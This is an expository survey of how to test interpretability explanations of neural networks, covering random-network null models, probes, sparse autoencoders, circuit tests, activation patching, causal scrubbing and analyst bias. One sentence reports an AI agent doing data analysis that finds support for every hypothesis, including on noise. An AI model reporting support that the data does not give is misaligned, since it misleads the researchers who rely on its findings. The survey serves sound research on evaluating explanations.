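$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of a patch in each map, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. If a method ignores the network and returns new random noise every time, the covariance is about zero, and so is the fraction. Under this test, that would count as an excellent response to randomisation. Gradients in ReLU networks are noisy, which may be one reason they passed.

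The other part is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. This is a good objection to partial randomisation, but it doesn't apply to the last step of the original experiment, where every layer was random and Guided Backpropagation still produced much the same map.

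The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to name only one of them. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that decided the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so this evidence gives no reason to prefer either method.

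Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied by keeping the idea and repairing the measurement. One repair averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the static. Gradient maps then did worse, while Guided Backpropagation scored about the same as before. The other repair randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

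$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the map for the trained network, $\hat e$ is the map for the random one, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a map's values, which is high when they spread evenly over their range. By this measure Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the original verdict. Every method reacted at least a little to random parameters, so every method passed if the question was yes or no. All of them scored poorly in absolute terms, though, and in some settings a map of random numbers didn't even come last. The test can reject a method that hardly reacts to the network, but it's a poor way to rank the rest.

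### The test step by step

*The Dead Salmons* generalises the comparison into a statistical test for any method:

1. Choose a null model, which is a network known to lack the mechanism in question. The simplest is the same network with random parameters.
2. Choose a statistic $T$ that measures how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy on new sentences.
3. Run the method on the real network and record the result, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
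4. Run the same method on $B$ null models and record each result, $T_b$.
5. Count the null models that did at least as well, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 null models does as well as the real network, $p = 1/21$, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does as well, $p$ rises to $2/21$, or about 0.095. The formula adds 1 to the top and bottom because it counts the real network too. If training had made no difference, the real network would be one of 21 interchangeable networks, with a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. With 100 null models, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/101$, or about 0.0099.

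"The same method" has to include everything the analyst did to get the explanation. Suppose an analyst tries sixty settings on the real network and keeps the best result, but runs each null model only once. The $p$-value is then invalid, because it compares the best of sixty results with single results. The analyst should also try all sixty settings on every null model and keep the best result from each.

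If an AI agent does the analysis, the agent is part of the method. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) runs agents repeatedly on real data and on noise. The first check is whether an agent's answers on the real data favour "yes" on average, and the second is whether they differ from its answers on noise. An agent that finds support for every hypothesis passes the first check and fails the second.

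The choice of null model decides what a pass means:

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All parameters random | Would the method find this in any network with the same design? |
| Random layers, original embeddings (the numbers that stand for each word before the first layer) | Was it already there in the embeddings? |
| One block of layers random | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
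| Activations rotated at random | Does it depend on these particular neurons? |
| A copy saved partway through training | Did it appear only later in training? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method score this well by fitting noise? |

A null model also has to suit the method. Rotating the activations makes sense as a null model for claims about single neurons, but every linear probe would fail that test. A probe does equally well on rotated activations because its weights can rotate to match.

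Most of these null models take little compute because they need no retraining. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which proposes a way to identify what a model's neurons respond to, requires two null tests. If either fails, the analyst should not interpret the profile. Seven further checks, such as those on the number and length of the prompts, only limit how the profile can be used.

### What probes find in random networks

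The appendix to *The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three kinds of probe. The first uses the activations of BERT, an early language model, averaged over the words of a film review, to predict whether the review is positive. The probe did far better than guessing at every layer. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters also did well, and the trained model was not statistically distinguishable from them at any layer, though its advantage tended to grow in the later layers.

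The second probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Its accuracy was highest in BERT's middle layers, as earlier research had found, and only those layers beat the random copies.

The third predicts a place's latitude and longitude from its name, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The null models kept the trained embeddings but had random layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so a probe could account for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates before any layer had run. Random layers lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. So the layers do learn some geography, but much less than an analyst would claim by comparing the probe with guessing.

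In the first experiment, both BERT and the random network contain information about sentiment. The random network turns each word into arbitrary but consistent numbers, so the average over a review still depends on which words are in it, and a probe can learn that the numbers for "awful" go with bad reviews. The relevant quantity is how much information BERT's training added, and the experiment gives no evidence that it added any. A fairer test of the layers would use a property that individual words don't reveal, such as whether a sarcastic review is favourable.

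### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of control on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activate the feature. In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network.

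When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, the descriptions scored little better than chance. The score seems to depend on the network receiving a consistent input for each word, but not much on what the network has learned to do with those inputs.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that features that respond to a single word, such as "Tuesday", are the easiest to describe, and that random networks have plenty of them. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this. Features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, whereas features in trained networks responded to increasingly varied words in later layers. An average score for the descriptions doesn't show this difference.

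The two sides disagree less than the first headlines suggested. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and they narrowed their paper's title from the original claim that autoencoders can interpret random networks. They also cite experiments that did distinguish trained from random models. Description scores separated the two when the models had only one layer, and autoencoders extracted considerably more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. The objection still holds against treating a high average score as proof that the network learned to use the features.

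A newer control randomises the autoencoder instead of the network. Each of an autoencoder's features has a direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when active, and a pattern that determines when it is active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze the directions at random values in one baseline, froze the patterns in another, and let the directions move a little during training in a third, "soft-frozen" baseline. They report that the baselines nearly match ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing which language it says people speak there.

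These near-matches are less damning than they seem because they come mainly from the soft-frozen baseline, which can still learn a great deal. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but this still allows a direction to reach a similarity of 0.6 with one that was orthogonal to its starting point. For comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used in the main experiments typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

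Autoencoders did worse when their directions were truly frozen. One type accounted for 85% of the variation in the activations when trained normally, 79% when soft-frozen and 58% when frozen. On fact editing, another type scored 0.72 to 0.74 when trained normally and 0.57 to 0.62 when frozen. Those two measures can therefore be used to distinguish learned features from random ones. On a third measure, how well the best single feature predicts a concept such as a product category, learned and random features tied at 0.70 in one comparison. Among tens of thousands of random features, a few will match almost any concept by luck.

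### Null tests for circuits

Random networks had also exposed the flexible mappings of Sutter and colleagues, which could fit an algorithm to an untrained language model. For a circuit, another natural comparison is with random subsets of the same network's connections. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made that comparison and also set three stricter tests:

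- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full network as the reverse.
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, how well the rest does on an example should be unrelated to how well the full network does.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the analyst has added to it.

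They applied these to six published circuits:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs written directly into a network | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Predicting a variable name in a program's documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Completing "John gave a drink to" | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year for the end of a war | fail | fail | fail |

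The last two circuits, both from GPT-2 small, are still far from arbitrary. Both matched the full model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But they are larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for John and Mary, and about half from the one for years, with little loss.

A pass on the equivalence or independence test deserves some suspicion. In most null tests the analyst has to find a significant difference to succeed, but a circuit passes these two when the analyst finds none. An analyst who used very few examples could therefore pass almost any circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their tests pass a bad circuit.

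### Planting a mechanism

The two programs in the table serve as the opposite control. Tracr, a compiler for neural networks, turns a short program into a network's parameters, so the analyst knows which connections carry out the program. One of the programs reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of the input that is the letter x. The true circuits passed all three tests, which makes it less likely that the other circuits failed because of flaws in the tests. The tests could still be at fault, because a compiled network contains little besides its program, and a correct circuit in a messier network might fail.

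Earlier tests also used planted mechanisms, though less formally. In one, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow, and LIME identified the snow. In another, which used the two-object images, both gradient methods identified the right object. Estimating how often a method would miss requires many planted answers, so success on a few striking cases isn't enough.

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, by adding together about 20 features drawn from a set of 3,200 random directions. To imitate real data, they made some features common and others rare, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on these activations, giving each one the total number of features and the number to expect at a time, which nobody knows for a real network.

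All four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Rarity wasn't the only difficulty, though. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a similar autoencoder, recovered only 3 out of 3,200.

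Reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether an autoencoder has found the right features, and with a real network the analyst can measure only the reconstruction (71% here), not the recovery rate (8%). That recovery rate can't be assumed to hold for language models, because it depends heavily on how many features are planted per dimension. Heap and colleagues got near-perfect recovery in their own toy test, given enough features and a well-chosen penalty on how many could be active. Earlier tests typically planted about twice as many features as dimensions, while Korznikov and colleagues planted 32 times as many. Their planted features also occurred independently of each other, unlike those of a real network.

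### Why passing both is a low bar

Comparing a trained network with random ones can show that an explanation depends on something the network learned, but the explanation can still describe that thing wrongly. For example, an analyst who reports only one pathway in the two-pathway network will pass this test and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons* calls the removal of such artefacts "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations can clear it.

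Researchers can also modify a method until it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) openly did this with two attribution methods, comparing each pixel's scores for all the labels and setting some of them to zero so that the map depends on more of what the network learned. The modified methods pass Adebayo and colleagues' tests, but the paper claims only that the change "possibly" improves the maps. Tests with planted mechanisms have a similar weakness, since a method tuned to recover compiled programs or independent features may be good at little else. Success on these tests carries over only if the real mechanism resembles the planted one, and to know that, an analyst would already need to know most of what the method is supposed to find.

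The analyst still chooses the null model. The probe for film reviews passes easily against guesswork but fails against random copies of BERT, so someone who wants a positive result can report only the first comparison. The remedy is to choose, before running the method, a null model that removes the claimed mechanism and as little else as possible. If the claim is that layer 6 of a model computes the length of a program, a network with random parameters throughout is too easy to beat. A better null model randomises only layer 6 and keeps every other layer as trained.

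## Testing an explanation by intervention and by prediction on new cases

An explanation that beats a null model may still be wrong about how the network works. An analyst can test it by using it to predict something nobody has observed yet, such as what the network will do without one of its parts or on an unfamiliar input. Experiments on a network's parts mostly test whether a part is necessary for a behaviour, meaning the network can't produce the behaviour without it, or sufficient, meaning the part can produce it without help from the others.

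| Experiment | Claim at risk | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the part | The part is necessary | The behaviour survives |
| Ablate everything else | The part is sufficient | The behaviour disappears |
| Copy the part's activation from a run on input $A$ into a run on input $B$ | The activation is enough to bring $A$'s answer with it | The network still gives $B$'s answer |
| Copy it from $B$ into $A$ | $A$'s answer depends on what the activation carries | The network still gives $A$'s answer |
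| Causal scrubbing | The listed parts and features account for the behaviour | Performance falls |

### Removing a part

To ablate a part, an analyst measures the behaviour, replaces the part's activations and measures again. The replacement can be zero, the average activation or, in resampling, the activation from another input chosen at random. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). People who call a part unimportant usually mean that its activations carry no information relevant to the task. They seldom mean that the network ignores the activations altogether, since a huge value there would wreck the output. Resampling removes the task-relevant information but keeps values that the part really produces. Zeros and averages can put the network in a state it never normally enters, and performance may fall for that reason alone.

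Ablation has refuted some attractive claims. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether a product review was favourable, in a network trained only to predict the next character of a review. This "sentiment neuron" became famous, but Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* that ablating it had little effect. The network therefore doesn't depend on the neuron, even though the neuron carries information about sentiment.

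The same gap between the information a network contains and the information it uses appears in image classifiers. Hayne and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, ablated groups of neurons in four classifiers and found only a weak relationship between the neurons that probes picked out and the neurons whose removal harmed performance. A neuron's selectivity combined with its average activity predicted the harm better.

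A network may normally use a part even if removing it barely lowers performance. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model and found that other layers compensated, much as backup heads do in GPT-2's circuit for completing "John gave a drink to". An ablation can therefore refute the claim that the network needs a part without showing whether that part normally does the job. To test that, an analyst can hold the later layers at the values they had before the ablation, so that they can't compensate, and measure the part's direct contribution.

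A large drop in performance can also mislead, because ablating a part that many tasks share, such as one that marks where a sentence begins, would damage almost any behaviour. An analyst who claims that a part serves one behaviour should therefore also predict which other behaviours will remain intact when it is ablated.

### Swapping activations between inputs

With an interchange intervention, which copies in an activation from a run on another input, the analyst can predict a particular new answer instead of mere damage. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe the procedure with a model that knows where landmarks are:

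1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but insert the stored activation.
3. See whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If the answer changes, the activation was enough to change it in that context. The experiment doesn't establish that the model stores the fact there, since the activation might only carry the name "Eiffel Tower" to a later part that looks up the city.

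The prediction is riskier when neither input would produce the predicted answer. Sutter and colleagues use the example of adding 27 and 64, which requires carrying a one. Adding 18 and 11 requires no carry. If a model stores "carry the one" as a separate variable, copying that variable from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 91 to 81. If the copied activation instead contained the second sum's final answer, the model would output 29.

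One of the parasite features they found, a two-dimensional part of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B, did well on this kind of test. But ablating it lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random two-dimensional parts left it at about 99.1%. They note that the drop might also be small because other parts of the model compensated, so the ablation is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't normally use this part.

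A failed swap is just as easy to overinterpret. The analyst has to propose the variables to test, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that testing the wrong ones can miss a real causal structure.

### The dispute over subspace patching

The two-dimensional part in the addition example is a subspace, a set of directions within an activation. In the simplest case there is one direction $\mathbf{v}$, of length 1. Patching along it from input $A$ into a run on input $B$ changes the activation $h_B$ to

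$$h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the positions of the two activations along $\mathbf{v}$. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a patch can succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It computes three activations, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. $h_1$ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but never varies, so only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Patching along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The difference in $h_1$ between the two runs makes $h_2$ nonzero, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. An analyst would conclude that this direction stores the input, although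 the patch never changed $h_3$.

They looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people and end with a phrase like "John gave a drink to". They trained directions to control which of the two names the model represents as coming first, so that a successful patch makes it predict the wrong name. They did this in one layer's MLP (a block of neurons that comes after the attention heads) and in the residual stream, the running total to which every part of the network adds its output. A score of 100% means the patch removed the model's average preference for the right name.

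| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected component of a direction is the part that the next set of weights maps to zero. Removing it eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, a sign of an illusion, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. Earlier work on the circuit had also found that this MLP contributes almost nothing.

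In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They had helped develop the method that trains these directions, and they regard the results as discoveries about how networks spread information across neurons. They mainly argue that the test would also rule out explanations that everyone accepts. In the copying network, if the direction consists of $h_3$ alone, removing its disconnected component and repeating the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which leaves only 20% of the effect.

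This objection is correct, and a simple calculation strengthens it. The supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect under the same test, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. Rescaling what remains to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, restores the full effect of both directions, so the test no longer distinguishes them. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in this network, since rotating its hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

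Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended measuring the share of the model's preference that is removed, because several parts often contribute to one answer, and three parts that each remove half the preference would together flip it. Wu and colleagues reply that this share can be large even when the output barely changes. For example, a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes half the preference. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably won't work for other facts, and ask for many training pairs and a separate test set.

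Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether a successful patch depended on them. Training a direction to patch along tended to find these pathways. In a task about "he" and "she", the planted pathways supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100% of successful patches, provided that they pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Measuring the distance between patched and natural activations didn't identify these patches, which were often closer to natural activations than patches that didn't rely on the planted pathways.

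They then looked for the same sign in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so on a singular/plural verb task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions the model mainly uses from the search. Their detector is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

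The failure that Makelov and colleagues described can happen, and training will use a hidden pathway where one exists, but nobody has established how often ordinary models contain such pathways. Sutter and colleagues broaden the concern by treating the original illusion as a special case of parasite features, whose two directions may both be active in the model's normal work. Whether any of this counts as an illusion depends on the claim. A hidden pathway can serve someone who only wants to control the model's answers, but it does not correctly explain how the model produces them.

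### Causal scrubbing

Ablations and swaps test one piece of an explanation at a time, while causal scrubbing tests the whole explanation at once by making every replacement that should leave the network's behavior unchanged if the explanation is true.

Redwood Research illustrates it with a network that reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. Part C and the third number don't matter. The procedure works backwards from the output:

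1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. For D, pick another input on which D should have the same value as on the reference input.
3. For A, pick an input on which A should have the same value as on D's input, and do the same for B. For example, (8, 0, 4) can stand in for (5, 6, 7) in A, because both begin with a number above 3.
4. Give C, and any number that a part supposedly ignores, values from random inputs.
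5. Run the network on this patchwork and score its output against the right answer for the reference input. Repeat many times and average.

If the average is much worse than the intact network's, the hypothesis has left something out or got something wrong. A good score supports the claim that the information in the hypothesis is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but doesn't show that all of it is necessary. For example, the hypothesis that everything in the network matters permits no replacements, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

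More specific hypotheses therefore tend to score lower. For a small network that checks whether brackets balance, Redwood Research recovered 88% and 84% of the performance with two partial versions of its explanation, but 72% with the full version, which combined as many as 51 inputs in one run. It also tested a popular account of induction, in which a language model continues a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". The simple account recovered 35% of the performance, and the figure rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow along several extra routes.

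Causal scrubbing can fail to reject a false explanation. If two features always occur together in the data, swapping inputs that agree on one also preserves the other, so the test could accept the claim that a component detects rare words when it actually detects long ones. An explanation can also score too well if it omits parts of the network that work against the behaviour, because scrambling those parts may strengthen the behaviour.

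It's also unclear how high a score should be. One of the authors later regretted thinking he could interpret the percentages, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would rather judge an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

### Does the explanation hold on new inputs?

People often label a neuron by reading the sentences that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this for the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, and found neurons that seemed to represent one idea in one dataset and a different idea in another. Each label looked convincing to anyone who saw only one dataset. An analyst can expose such a label by writing it down, using it to predict which sentences from another dataset will activate the neuron, and counting the errors.

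The refusal feature from chat transcripts showed that later methods have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Li and colleagues (2025) as evidence that circuits also often fail to generalise. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accordingly treats interventions on grammar circuits as evidence only of the circuits' role "within the tested setting".

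In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations carry over between models and tasks. They studied latent reasoning models, which work through a problem in activations instead of written words. At each step, the model feeds its last activation, called a latent thought, back in as its next input. Earlier researchers had decoded these thoughts in two models, Coconut and CODI. They saw a search along several routes at once in Coconut and a scratchpad of intermediate results in CODI.

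Aswal and colleagues trained a control that has fixed, learned markers in place of the fed-back thoughts. It showed the same signs of search as Coconut, and its markers yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI's thoughts did. The patterns were real, but they can't be evidence that feeding thoughts back produces search or a scratchpad. The researchers then removed the thoughts altogether and measured accuracy:

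| Model | Graph puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control with fixed markers | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut did just as well without its thoughts on graph puzzles, where the search supposedly took place, but depended on them heavily for arithmetic. Mixing the stages of its training reversed both results, so a result from one version of Coconut on one task is weak evidence about other versions or tasks. The models were small, and the researchers trained a separate one for each task, which may explain some of the difference between tasks. Coconut may also have compensated for the missing thoughts, since strongly amplifying certain directions in its thoughts changed its answers to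 the graph puzzles, even though it didn't need the thoughts to solve them.

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It confirms that latent thoughts are often unnecessary on logic puzzles, but where the models needed them, the expected reasoning steps could be decoded in up to 65 to 93% of correct answers. The two findings are compatible, and they suggest checking that the thoughts matter for the task before interpreting them.

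### Can people use it to predict the model?

If an explanation tells people how a model works, they should be better at guessing what it will do next. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested this in *It Takes Two to Tango* with a model that answers questions about pictures. People predicted its answers and failures better after seeing about 50 examples of its behaviour. Showing them the model's confidence, or maps meant to show which parts of the picture it used, didn't help.

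Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) obtained a slightly better result in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Saliency maps helped people notice some of the features an image classifier was sensitive to, but helped them very little to predict its output for new images. Colin, Fel and colleagues found in a larger study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), that the benefit varied widely with the task. For example, attribution maps helped people detect that a classifier relied on a misleading background, but did not help them understand its failures on a broad range of photographs.

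Studies that ask people to predict a model's outputs using an explanation test whether the explanation is useful, not whether it is faithful. People can misread a faithful explanation, and they can predict a competent model quite well by solving the task themselves. These studies therefore need a comparison group that makes the same predictions without the explanation. It also helps to include cases where the model errs, because people can't predict those errors from general knowledge.

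### When the score becomes the target

Automatic scores are cheaper than experiments on people, but they are easy to inflate. Two common ones apply to explanations that highlight the important words in a text. Let $p(x)$ be the network's probability for its original answer given the whole text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

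If an explanation has identified the important words, deleting them should greatly lower the model's confidence in its prediction, which gives a high comprehensiveness score. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when only those words are kept, so despite its name, it should be low.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly improved both scores without changing the model's predictions or its explanations on ordinary texts. They could do this because highlighted words on their own, and texts with those words removed, look unlike anything the model normally reads. For example, a classifier might be 90% sure that a review is negative. Removing the highlighted word "awful" lowers this to 70%, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.2, and keeping only "awful" lowers it to 60%, giving a sufficiency of 0.3. If the classifier is given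 a rule that recognises these fragments and answers 90% for the highlighted words and 0% for the remaining text, comprehensiveness rises to 0.9 and sufficiency falls to a perfect 0, while real reviews get the same predictions and highlighting as before.

Searching for a direction can inflate its intervention score. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, noticed that intervening on a learned direction often changes a model's output more than copying the whole activation does. On one benchmark, directions trained by the usual method scored two to three times as high as the whole activation. Both of the directions learned by Makelov and colleagues also scored higher than the whole activation, including the one they consider faithful.

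Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole activation. If one direction has three times the effect of the whole, the rest must have twice the effect of the whole in the opposite direction. Training that rewards larger effects will favor such a direction, whether or not it isolates the concept better. When the researchers instead trained directions to match the effect that the network itself produces, most of the excess disappeared. A direction that scores higher than the whole activation is therefore a reason to check the training objective before crediting the explanation.

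### What a good test looks like

An explanation might claim that a direction in GPT-2's residual stream records which name came first. A test of this claim should specify the layer, the direction and the expected change in the answer, so that other damage to the model's output doesn't count as success. It should also set a threshold, for example that patching flips at least 70% of answers. The test sentences should have names and wording that weren't used to find the direction.

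The test also needs a rival explanation that makes a different prediction. Here the rival is that training found a direction that can change the model's answers but that the model doesn't use without intervention. Both explanations predict that patching will flip the answers, so even a 100% success rate couldn't distinguish them. Their predictions differ when the analyst removes the direction and holds the later layers fixed. If the model uses the direction, removing it should shrink the model's preference for the right name much more than removing a random direction would. If the model doesn't use it, the two removals should shrink that preference by about the same amount.

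## Keeping the explainer's expectations out of the explanation

Even a well-designed test needs an explainer, the person or model that turns its results into an explanation. Explainers start with expectations about what a network is doing, and those expectations can end up in the explanation even if they are wrong.

### How people's expectations get in

An explainer's expectations can enter an explanation through the choice of examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata describes a case from his own work. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They took this as evidence for superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. The circuit helped persuade much of the field of this idea, but Cammarata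 writes, "It was the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw". He thinks they misread even that one, because no later part of the network recovers the car feature from the dog neurons.

People also name features after their most striking cases. Cammarata mentions a language model's "Titanic" neuron, which also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. The name fits the strongest activations, and an analyst who reads only those will see no reason to change it. The label depends on what the labeller read, as with the BERT neurons that seemed to represent different ideas in different datasets.

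Expectations can also affect when an analyst stops looking for an explanation. The analyst of the hospital's model accepted the SHAP plot once blood pressure ranked first. Similarly, people may accept a saliency map as an explanation when it merely resembles an edge detector's output, because they expect to see the object's outline.

### When evidence overrides a prior belief

Expectations do no lasting harm if the evidence is strong enough to correct them. Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction. For two rival explanations $A$ and $B$, and a result $E$,

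$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times likelier the result is under $A$ than under $B$.

Suppose $A$ is that a neuron detects the Titanic and $B$ is that it detects ships in general. A believer gives $A$ a probability of 0.8, and a sceptic gives it 0.2. They look at passages about the Titanic, and the neuron is active on all of them. Both explanations predict this equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither person should change their probability, however many such passages they read.

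Now they try a passage about a ferry, and the neuron does not activate. Suppose this has a 90% chance under $A$ and a 30% chance under $B$, a ratio of 3. The believer's odds rise from 4 to 12, and the sceptic's from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Evidence | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Any number of results that $A$ and $B$ predict equally | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One result three times likelier under $A$ | 0.92 | 0.43 |
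| Three such results | 0.99 | 0.87 |

After three results, the gap between them has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.12. More evidence of the same kind would make it as small as they like, unless one of them started with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The three results have to be independent, though, because three passages about the same ferry provide little more evidence than one.

The same arithmetic shows why a hand-picked example is weak evidence. Suppose the believer reads 20 passages about other ships and reports one on which the neuron stayed quiet. The chance of finding at least one such passage is $1 - 0.7^{20}$, or 99.9%, if $B$ is true, and practically 100% if $A$ is true. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1, so a reader who knows about the search should learn almost nothing from the example.

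Bayes' rule doesn't correct for an analyst's expectations when they affect the likelihood ratio. If the neuron is half as active on the ferry as on the Titanic, the believer may count it as quiet on the ferry, while the sceptic may not. They need to agree on a threshold for "quiet" before they look at the activations.

### Labels written by language models

A large model has far too many neurons for people to label by hand, so researchers often use a language model to write a short description of each neuron from the texts on which it is most active. This keeps the analyst's hopes for a particular result out of the description, but the language model has its own expectations from training and is very good at finding a common theme in almost anything.

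An automated label can also miss what a neuron does, because it describes only when the neuron is active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label doesn't mention John.

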